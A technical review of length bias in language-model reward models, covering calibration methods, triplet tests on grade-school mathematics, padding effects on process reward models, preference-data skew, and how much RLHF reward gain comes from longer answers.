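Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, propose removing length bias from rewards after scoring, without retraining the reward model. They treat each reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the answer's length in characters. To estimate the bias, they fit a curve of reward against length to all the scored answers. At each length, they fit a straight line to answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest, and then repeat the fit with less weight on outliers. They subtract this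 curve from the rewards to calibrate them. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average across the dataset. If longer answers are better on average, the calibration removes reward they deserve. Fitting one curve to all prompts together causes another problem. In the invented example above, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.02 points per word, although the reward within each prompt falls by 0.02. Subtracting the line brings the pooled correlation to zero but doubles the penalty within prompts to 0.04 points per word.

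Fein and colleagues tested the calibration on the five reward models under best-of-64 selection. For AlpacaEval, they fitted the curve on 293 prompts and evaluated it on the other 512. For GSM8K, they used 512 questions for fitting and 807 for evaluation. On AlpacaEval, the calibration cut the mean absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

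The table gives the results after calibration. The win rate compares the answers the calibrated reward model selected with those the original selected, after a statistical adjustment for length, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.015 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
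| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.146 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.112 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.134 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.074 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, all four newer models ended with a negative within-prompt correlation, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. In their discussion of the same experiment, Lamparth and colleagues point out that the pooled figure indicates success even where the selected answers became worse, as they did with AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, whose win rates fell significantly below 50%.

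On GSM8K, calibration instead increased the four newer models' preference for long answers. Subtracting a curve can have this effect only if the curve falls with length. This is probably because hard problems lead to long solutions that are often wrong, so rewards pooled across problems fall with length even though the reward model is nearly neutral to length within each problem. The calibration would then be correcting for a length penalty that the reward model barely applies.

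The method is still useful for some models. It brought DeBERTa, the only strongly biased model of the five, much closer to zero on both sets. Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models from the 2024 leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and found an average gain of 3.11 points, with larger gains for more biased models. That benchmark compares answers to the same prompt, so for those models the pooled curve must have captured some of the length bias within prompts. For a reward model that is already close to neutral within prompts, the curve mostly reflects differences between prompts, so subtracting it adds a bias.

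### From a correlation to longer answers

A developer can use the within-prompt correlation to estimate roughly how much best-of-n selection will lengthen answers. If lengths and rewards are approximately normally distributed, the best of 64 answers has a reward about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected increase in length, also in standard deviations, is 2.3 times the correlation. If answer lengths for a prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a correlation of 0.134, which Skywork-Llama-8B has on AlpacaEval, adds about 16 tokens, and a correlation of 0.72 adds about 84. The estimate applies only to answers like those in the sample. A policy in training may produce answers of lengths that the SFT model never produced, so the developer should repeat the measurement on the policy's own answers as training proceeds.

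The forecast doesn't show whether the longer answers are better, because a within-prompt correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. With an answer key, a tester can reduce this problem by computing the correlation among correct answers only, though these still differ in clarity and detail.

The same confusion affects corrections that aim for a within-prompt correlation of zero. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues derived the length direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, without checking that these answers were equally good. Removing this direction reduced the mean absolute within-prompt correlation to 0.035 and improved the win rate for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation moved from −0.061 to −0.011, but the win rate was 46.2%, lower than with the pooled calibration.

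## Testing reward models on short and long answers of equal correctness

A correlation cannot fully separate length from quality, but questions with an answer key let a tester hold correctness fixed and change the length. For each question, the tester builds a triplet:

1. Sample many answers from a language model and check their final results against the key.
2. Keep one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length.
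3. Have a language model rewrite the correct answer at two or three times the length, with the same result.
4. Score all three and record whether each correct answer beats the incorrect one.

Write r_C, r_V and r_I for the rewards of the concise correct, verbose correct and incorrect answers. Then

- concise accuracy = share of questions with r_C > r_I
- verbose accuracy = share of questions with r_V > r_I

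Both accuracies use the same questions and incorrect answers, so hard questions and plausible errors affect them equally. If extra words don't affect the reward, the two accuracies should match, whether the scorer is good (90% on both) or useless (50% on both). A higher verbose accuracy means that the scorer rewards length, and a lower one means that it penalizes length.

The difference between concise and verbose accuracy is also the minimum share of questions on which the extra words change the outcome. If concise accuracy is 80% and verbose accuracy is 60%, then on at least 20% of the questions the scorer scores the concise correct answer above the incorrect one but does not score the verbose correct answer above it.

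### Five reward models on grade-school mathematics

Fein and colleagues ran this test in 2026 on problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers drew one correct and one incorrect solution from them. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

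The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer. The last two columns show results from the same test after the researchers removed the direction in the model's internal state that represents length.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Change in points | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
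| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the 2023 model, does no better than chance when the correct and incorrect answers have similar lengths. Its 83.7% on verbose answers therefore comes from the roughly 290 extra words, not from any ability to check arithmetic. A test that used only the verbose answers would have ranked it the best of the five models.

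The four newer models show the reverse. They rank most of the concise correct answers above the incorrect ones, but all four do worse when the correct answer is long. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the incorrect answer to the verbose correct one on almost 44% of questions. On at least a quarter of all questions, it would have chosen correctly if the correct answer had been shorter. A reward model can reasonably prefer a correct 171-word solution to a grade-school problem over a correct 477-word one, and Fein and colleagues do not require neutrality in that comparison. Their standard is that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer.

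Accuracy could also fall towards 50% because a reward model fails to follow the reasoning in a long text and chooses almost at random, even without a length penalty. The correction helps separate the two explanations. It raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's verbose accuracy by 19 points without lowering its concise accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the model had failed to follow the long solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the rise of about two points was not statistically significant, so its smaller drop may be due more to difficulty following long solutions than to a length penalty.

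### Where the penalty may come from

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbose answers. This is plausible, because if curation leaves the preferred answers shorter on average, a reward model can lower its loss by penalizing length. *RRM* (2024), which describes a method for making reward models more robust, reports such a shift in answer length. The preferred answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but after rebalancing, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

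Benchmarks may have added to the effect. *RewardBench* (2024) used preferred answers that were similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, because reward models were known to tend to favor longer answers. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) later found that the longer answer was preferred in only 6.5% of the benchmark's mathematics pairs. A program that always chose the shorter answer would do very well in that category, so developers who selected models by their RewardBench scores could have selected for a length penalty without noticing. No experiment has tested whether this happened with the four models above.

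The data cannot be the whole explanation, because the three Skywork models come from the same training pipeline, yet their accuracy drops by 7.5 to 13.9 points depending on the underlying language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on this family, stresses the quality of the data over the strength of the underlying model. For mathematics, however, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that the underlying model mattered far more than the source of the preference data.

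High benchmark scores did not prevent the problem either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in a test of mathematical judgment. The same model lost 7.5 points when the correct answers became longer.

### Why the same models can favor longer ordinary answers

The four newer models still have positive pooled correlations between reward and length on RewardBench 2. They could be penalizing length itself if the longer answers in that benchmark also have more content, but the rewritten answers mostly lack this extra content.

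Suppose a reward model gives one point for each useful item and subtracts 0.005 points per word. An ordinary answer with 2 items in 100 words gets 1.5, and one with 5 items in 300 words gets 3.5, so reward rises with length even though the model penalizes each word. If someone stretches the first answer to 300 words without adding an item, its reward falls to 0.5.

The range of lengths also matters. The rewrites are nearly three times as long as the originals, and a penalty that starts only at unusual lengths would hardly affect a correlation among answers of normal length. Consistent with this, the correction changed AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards on RewardBench 2 by less than 10% for shorter answers but by up to 20% for long ones.

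The triplet result is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the penalty does in ordinary use. In Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test on GSM8K, removing the length direction changed the accuracy of the four newer models by at most 0.2 points. The candidates probably seldom differed by 300 words. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. A length penalty matters more when a policy tends to write long explanations or a developer wants them, for example in a mathematics tutor.

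### Limits of the test

The five models scored only solutions to grade-school math problems. These problems suit the test because a solution can be lengthened or shortened without changing its result, but a penalty on 477-word arithmetic solutions may not carry over to legal advice or programming. Open questions usually have no answer key, and a rewrite that adds explanation may improve the answer.

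One small model also wrote every text. Fein and colleagues say they checked the sampled solutions but don't mention checking the rewrites. A rewrite that introduced a mistake would make a sound reward model look biased against length. Such mistakes are unlikely to account for all of AllenAI-Llama-8B's 25-point drop, since Skywork-Llama-8B lost only 7.5 points on the same texts. A tester can rule them out by checking the final result of each rewrite and reading a sample in full.

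The writer's style may matter as well. In a separate experiment, the same researchers measured how much more typical a text was of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than of other language models. The four newer reward models gave somewhat higher rewards to more typical texts, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.19, but DeBERTa did not. Rewrites by a second model would show how much of the effect comes from the writer, and the double rewriting used in *RATE* would show how much comes from rewriting itself.

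The triplet also lacks a verbose incorrect answer. With one, the tester could compare two long answers and see whether the reward model still scores the correct one higher. If accuracy returned to its level on concise answers, the drop would be due to a length penalty. If it stayed low, the model would have trouble evaluating long solutions. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a related design for training. It trains the reward model on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content, so that the model learns to score content separately from verbosity. The paper reports less length bias and more concise policies.

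A bias affects accuracy only when it changes which answer wins. If a correct answer leads by 5 points and verbosity lowers its score by 2, it still wins, and both accuracies stay the same. Testers should also report the average of r_V − r_C, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards so that readers can compare models with different scales.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use it to choose among candidate solutions or as a reward in training, and combine the step scores by taking, for example, the average, the lowest or the last. A solution can become longer through wordier steps or additional steps.

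In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened each step of an answer, either by repeating it word for word or by instructing DeepSeek-V3 to reword it at greater length while keeping the number of steps and any mistakes. A manual check of 300 reworded pairs judged 95.3% to have the same meaning. The longer steps consistently received higher scores.

They then gave process reward models 16 solutions to each question, eight original and eight lengthened. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, their own uncorrected model chose a correct solution for 44.8% of questions. To correct it, they trained it together with a second network that estimates the effect of length, then subtracted that estimate and a small penalty per token from its scores. Accuracy rose to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. A simpler version of the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM,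 an open model, from 45.0% to 49.0%. Because half of the candidates had been deliberately lengthened, the reduction in length would be smaller on ordinary solutions. When the penalty was a thousand times as strong, accuracy fell to 38.8%, below that of the uncorrected model.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion. They used GPT-4o to add redundant language to solutions or remove it, then scored the results with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and a process reward model from Skywork. On a scale from 0 to 1, the vast majority of scores moved by less than 0.1. They suggest that these models have largely overcome the length bias of earlier reward models. But a shift of 0.05 can change which of two candidates is chosen if they score 0.96 and 0.93, so small shifts are compatible with the selection results in *CoLD*.

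Adding steps has a clearer effect. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions without changing the final answer. Their dataset has 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, about half with a deliberately planted error. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the altered solutions from all the paper's tests and judged that the added steps left the answer unchanged in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning valid in 96.4%. The table shows how well each model's scores tracked correctness before and after the insertion, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%.

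| Process reward model | Correlation with correctness, before | After | Solutions gaining over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.345 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 38.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 22.4% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | 1.9% |

RLHFlow-PRM hardly tracked correctness to begin with, so its apparent robustness means little. Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly, by 0.027, but its scores became much less informative. When neutral filler replaced the restatements, its correlation fell by only 0.012, so extra text that looks like reasoning affects the model more than length itself does.

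When the score of a solution is the average over its steps, simple arithmetic explains how padding can raise it. If a solution has k steps with an average score of s, and someone adds m steps with an average score of t, then

change in score = m / (k + m) × (t − s)

provided the original steps keep their scores. Suppose a flawed solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. Restating the two sound steps adds two more scores of 0.9 and lifts the average to 0.63, although the error is still there. A correct solution that already averages 0.9 gains nothing, so the gap between right and wrong solutions narrows. If the lowest step decides the score, the flawed solution stays at 0.1.

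This may explain part of the disagreement about Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, because Tiwari and colleagues scored it by its lowest step. The two papers also count changes differently. A rise from 0.40 to 0.46 is below the 0.1 that Tiwari and colleagues treat as small, but it is a 15% increase, which exceeds the 10% threshold of Shihab and colleagues. Both papers cover only mathematics.

Language models prompted to rate steps can instead underrate long steps more than short ones. *LUCID* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of reasoning steps with the true share of correct steps. The ratings were 7 to 10 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters and about 30 points too low for longer ones. Long steps tend to come late in a solution and to contain calculations. GPT-5-mini underrates steps with either trait, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to length.

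## How the bias varies with training data and model size

A reward model's length bias can come from its preference pairs or from the language model it is built on. The pairs are easier to examine because that doesn't require running a model.

### Checking preference data for skew

Length heuristic accuracy is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer:

length heuristic accuracy = pairs whose preferred answer is longer / pairs whose answers differ in length

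A value of 50% means no skew. Singhal and colleagues found 55.7% for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect even the WebGPT skew.

Even if raters prefer the longer answer in 50% of pairs overall, the dataset can contain opposite skews. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs the answers differ by fewer than 20 tokens, and raters prefer the longer one 40 times. In the other 40 pairs the answers differ by more than 100 tokens, and raters prefer the longer one only 10 times. The overall share is 50%, yet a reward model could learn from these pairs to favor slightly longer answers and penalize much longer ones. Testers should therefore also compute the share separately for small and large length differences, and for each source if the dataset combines several.

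The figure also gives a baseline for a reward model's accuracy. The standard WebGPT reward model was right on 61.5% of held-out pairs, only about six points more than always picking the response with more tokens would achieve on data with the same skew.

### Why the strongest skew did not give the strongest correlation

The reward model trained on WebGPT had the highest within-prompt correlation between reward and length (0.72, against 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack), even though WebGPT has the least skewed pairs and RLCD the most. This can happen because skew affects how much the reward rises with length, while the correlation also depends on how much the reward varies for other reasons.

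The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first quantity. If a reward model knew only which answer was longer, it would minimize its loss by scoring that answer higher by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the length heuristic accuracy. This gap is 0.23 points for WebGPT, 0.39 for Stack and 0.54 for RLCD, the same order as the skew. Now let s_L be the standard deviation of the part of the reward that depends on length, and s_O that of the rest. If the two parts are independent and the first rises in a straight line with length, then

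correlation = s_L / √(s_L² + s_O²)

When s_L and s_O are both 0.3, the correlation between reward and length is 0.71. It falls to 0.51 when s_L doubles to 0.6 and s_O rises to 1.0. A reward model's scores can therefore correlate strongly with length even if length changes them only slightly, provided the model has learned little else.

WebGPT fits this description, since its reward model barely outperforms the length heuristic. The RLCD model reaches 80% accuracy, about 17 points above the heuristic, so it must have learned a good deal besides length. This doesn't explain why RLCD's correlation is higher than Stack's, because the Stack model exceeds the heuristic by only about 10 points. RLCD's stronger skew may be the reason, or the qualities that distinguish a helpful reply from a deliberately unhelpful one may also tend to make it longer.

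### Which pairs the reward model learns

To find out how the preference arises, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs, or passes over the data, and tracked their confidence on every training pair. Confidence is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. A confidence of 2 means the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, and −2 means 12%. The researchers averaged each pair's confidence over epochs two to five, leaving out the first as too noisy, then grouped pairs with similar averages and computed each group's length heuristic accuracy.

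Most pairs had an average confidence near zero, so even after several passes the model had hardly learned to tell their answers apart. Among the other pairs, confidence rose steadily with length heuristic accuracy. When the model was confidently right, the preferred answer was usually the longer one. In almost all of its confident mistakes, the model chose a longer answer that the rater had rejected. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

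Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which length gives the right answer. The plots alone cannot establish this, because any reward model that scores by length will be most confident where lengths differ most, whichever pairs it learned from. Retraining on selected pairs is a better test, and its results are mixed. When the researchers removed the pairs with confidence near zero and trained on the rest, the pattern of confidence kept its shape, which suggests that a small part of the data is enough to produce the length preference. But training only on low-confidence pairs left the correlation with length on WebGPT at 0.67, so the confident pairs are not necessary for it.

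The paper also suggests that the reward model relies on length when it can't learn clear features from most of the data, and this explanation fits better. When the easy pairs were removed from RLCD, the model's confidence on the remaining pairs clustered around zero, much as it did on WebGPT. The removed pairs had apparently taught the model something other than length.

### Balancing, mismatched answers and low-confidence pairs

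The same researchers retrained their reward models on length-balanced pairs, on data with mismatched answers added, and on low-confidence pairs only. They balanced the pairs in 10-token bins of length difference, which brings the accuracy of the length heuristic to about 50%.

The mismatched answers came from adding 25% more pairs. Each new pair ranked an answer that raters had rejected above one that had won on a different prompt, so the reward model has to check whether an answer fits the question. The method was not designed to counter length bias, but it probably does so in a second way too, because winning answers tend to be longer and they lose in the new pairs.

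Balancing eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. With equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, length alone doesn't predict the label, but the model can still reward another feature that is more common in long answers. For example, if helpful RLCD replies contain more suggestions, a reward model that counts suggestions will still score longer replies higher. Singhal and colleagues did not test for such a feature, so it is unclear whether the remaining correlation is a bias in the strict sense.

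Balancing also lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The held-out pairs presumably have the same skew as the original training data, so part of the drop is accuracy that the models had gained from the length shortcut.

The researchers then trained policies with PPO on these reward models. The table shows each policy's mean answer length in tokens and its win rate against the policy trained on the standard reward model, as judged by simulated annotators.

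| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length-balanced | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The balanced Stack policy is the most convincing success. It won 57% of comparisons with answers 109 tokens shorter than the standard policy's, and its true advantage could be larger because the annotators may favor length. Balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy on skewed held-out pairs by eight points, but the policy improved, so that accuracy was a poor guide to the reward model's usefulness in training.

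On RLCD, no change to the data improved on the standard reward model. Adding mismatched answers cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard training, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons. A lower correlation on the SFT model's answers therefore doesn't guarantee shorter answers after training. On WebGPT, adding mismatched answers shortened the policy's answers by 40% with almost no drop in win rate.

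### Reweighting pairs by their effect on a benchmark

Balancing treats all pairs with the same length difference alike, even when the longer answer was better. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead keep all the pairs and weight each one according to its effect on a benchmark. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on about 75,000 pairs from the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset.

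The benchmark, RM-Bench, has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings. On the Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on the Hard split the incorrect one does, and on the Normal split the styles match. A reward model that favors long or formatted answers does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The Gemma model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, so it preferred the incorrect answer in more than half of the Hard comparisons.

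The method has three steps.

1. Sample 400 versions of the trained model with slightly different weights that still fit the training data, and record the loss on every training pair and on each benchmark split.
2. Compute how the losses vary together. If a pair's loss and the Hard loss tend to fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
3. Find the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, then retrain with these weights.

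The quantity in the second step is called the susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − mean training loss)

In this case, 5.3% of the weights are negative. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swap the preferred and rejected answers and use the weight's absolute value.

Over five runs, accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. It fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which was used in choosing the settings but not in computing the weights. Pairs in which the preferred answer had more words tended to get lower weights, but the correlation was only −0.23.

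Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple penalty on long winners would work as well as their method. They built a length-only baseline in which the weight is a linear function of the difference in word count. The table compares the two in a single run.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
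| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only model clearly overcorrects. It does better when the correct answer is the plainer one than when it is the more elaborate one, and it loses 9.4 points on RewardBench 2.

However, the baseline was extreme. Its formula sets a pair's weight to about 0.97 − 2.5z when z is between −1 and 1, and to 1 otherwise, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pair's difference in word count (preferred minus rejected) exceeds the average. The weight is negative when z is between about 0.4 and 1, so the baseline reverses the labels of many pairs just because the preferred response is moderately longer. The comparison therefore rules out only this crude use of length, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a milder, tuned version might do better.

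Patterning also overcorrected in one area. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to answer. On the Easy pairs for these questions, accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal no more than half as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the gain on Hard was unaffected. The longer answers in these pairs had won because they helped the user, and a correction aimed at length cannot separate them from answers that won because they were long.

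A more detailed target, with separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, avoided the collapse. The resulting weights had almost no correlation with length, but the gain on Hard fell to 10.2 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3. Computing the susceptibilities also took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, whereas balancing needs only token counts.

### Larger models on the same data

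A larger reward model might rely less on length because it can detect more of what makes an answer good. In an early test, Singhal and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter Llama with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and accuracy rose from 80% on RLCD to 81.2%. They concluded that size was not the main bottleneck, but they gave no length correlation for the larger model, so the result doesn't show whether it relied less on length. The two models also belong to different generations, so size was not the only change.

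*Loose lips sink ships* reports larger gains for the BLOOMZ family on Anthropic's data. Accuracy was 57.1% with 560 million parameters, 59.8% with 1.7 billion, 63.2% with 3 billion and 67.5% with 7.1 billion. Zhao and colleagues found that the longer answer won in 58% of their Anthropic pairs, so the smallest model was no more accurate than always picking the longer answer would be on similar data. The larger models must have learned something besides length, but without length correlations we can't tell whether they also relied less on it.

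RM-Bench results are more informative because the gap between a model's Easy and Hard accuracy shows how much style affects its choices. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 2 on the same Skywork pairs, five times each. They also cite scores from the report on the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
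|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 75,000 pairs | 2B | 85.8% | 41.5% | 44.3 |
| | 9B | 87.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| | 27B | 87.7% | 44.3% | 43.4 |
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| | 1.7B | 93.0% | 59.7% | 33.3 |
| | 4B | 92.1% | 67.9% | 24.2 |
| | 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |

In the Gemma series, a model more than thirteen times as large had practically the same gap, while in Skywork-V2 a similar increase in size cut the gap by more than a third. A larger model may benefit only if the training pairs give it something better than style to learn from, but the two series differ in model family and training recipe as well as data.

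The gap is an imperfect measure of length bias because RM-Bench changes formatting along with length. The gap can also shrink without any change in the style preference, because a model that recognizes errors more reliably has fewer close decisions that style could change. Accuracy on matched styles rose from 78.0% to 85.7% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, so better error recognition probably explains part of the decrease in the gap.

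Wang and colleagues also used the weights they had computed on the 9B Gemma model to retrain the 2B and 27B Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B, about as much as for the 9B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama. Gemma models seem to learn their style preference from much the same pairs at all three sizes, whereas Llama may learn it from different ones.

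### Same size, different training

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of length alone in two Skywork-V2 models built on Qwen3, one with 8B parameters and one with 0.6B. The larger model was no less biased. In the triplet test, the 8B model lost 13.9 points and the 0.6B model lost 11.8, and their within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval were nearly equal.

The two sizes did differ in how they represent length. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise answers using the reward model's internal state, and it separated them perfectly for both models. They then removed the direction the classifier had used and trained a second classifier, which scored 0.770 for the small model and 0.655 for the large one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small model apparently spreads information about length over more directions, so a correction that removes only one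 direction could be less complete. This made no visible difference in the triplet test, where both models were still about three points less accurate on verbose answers than on concise ones after correction.

Training made a much larger difference than size. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost more than three times as many points as Skywork-Llama-8B in the triplet test. Both are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference must come from the preference data or the way the developers trained on it. Similarly, on RM-Bench, the Llama 3.1 8B model that Wang and colleagues trained on 75,000 pairs had a gap of 39.6 points between Easy and Hard, compared with 10.5 for Skywork-V2 on the same base.

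The underlying model may matter too. For Anthropic's data, *Loose lips sink ships* reports pooled correlations between reward and length of 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. All three models have about 7 billion parameters. Differences in the answers being scored could explain part of this spread.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size on length bias. The Gemma series comes closest because it uses the same data and model family at three sizes, but its benchmark mixes length with formatting. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one family on the same pairs, score the same answers with every model, and report the within-prompt correlation and the triplet accuracies at each size. Repeating the test with length-balanced training pairs would show whether larger models still acquire the length bias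 when length no longer predicts the label.

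## How much of an RLHF gain comes from longer answers

RLHF usually raises a policy's average reward and lengthens its answers. If the reward model favors length, some of the increase in reward comes from the extra words, and a developer who reports the increase should know how much. The correlation between reward and length before training can only predict this amount. After training, the developer can estimate it by comparing the rewards of the policy's answers with those of SFT model answers of the same length.

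### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues introduced the non-length reward gain for this purpose. It takes four steps.

1. Sample answers to the same held-out prompts from the SFT model and the trained policy, and score them all with the reward model.
2. Sort the answers into narrow buckets by length. Singhal and colleagues used buckets of 20 tokens.
3. In each bucket, subtract the mean reward of the SFT answers from the mean reward of the policy's answers.
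4. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it contains from both models together.

For bucket b, let n_b be the number of answers from both models and d_b the difference in mean reward. Then

non-length reward gain = Σ_b n_b d_b / Σ_b n_b

The non-length share is this amount divided by the total increase in mean reward. An invented example with two buckets and 100 answers from each model shows the calculation.

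| Bucket | SFT answers | Mean reward | Policy answers | Mean reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Long | 20 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| All | 100 | 1.20 | 100 | 2.06 | 0.86 |

Each bucket contains 100 answers in total, so the non-length reward gain is (100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.2, or 23% of the total gain of 0.86. The other 0.66 comes from the move to longer answers. The share of long answers rose by 60 percentage points, and long answers score 1.10 more than short ones when the two models' bucket means are averaged, which gives 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.66. The two parts add up exactly to the total gain if both samples are the same size and every bucket contains answers from both models.

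Some length buckets contain answers from only one model because training has moved most answers out of the original length range. The models can't be compared in those buckets, so the result describes only the lengths that both models produce.

A bucket may also compare answers to different prompts. If training lengthens every answer by 100 tokens, the bucket for 200 to 220 tokens compares the policy's answers to prompts that used to get about 100 tokens with SFT answers to prompts that already got about 200. Preference data do not determine how rewards compare across prompts, so part of the reward difference within the bucket may be meaningless. A tester can avoid this by sampling several SFT answers per prompt and subtracting their mean reward from every reward for that prompt, which leaves the total gain unchanged.

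### Three policies from 2023

Singhal and colleagues applied the measure to policies trained with PPO on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. The policies started from supervised fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each run took 150 to 200 steps, and the comparison used 500 answers per model.

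| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers, whose average length grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The figures are approximate. Mean rewards given elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10.

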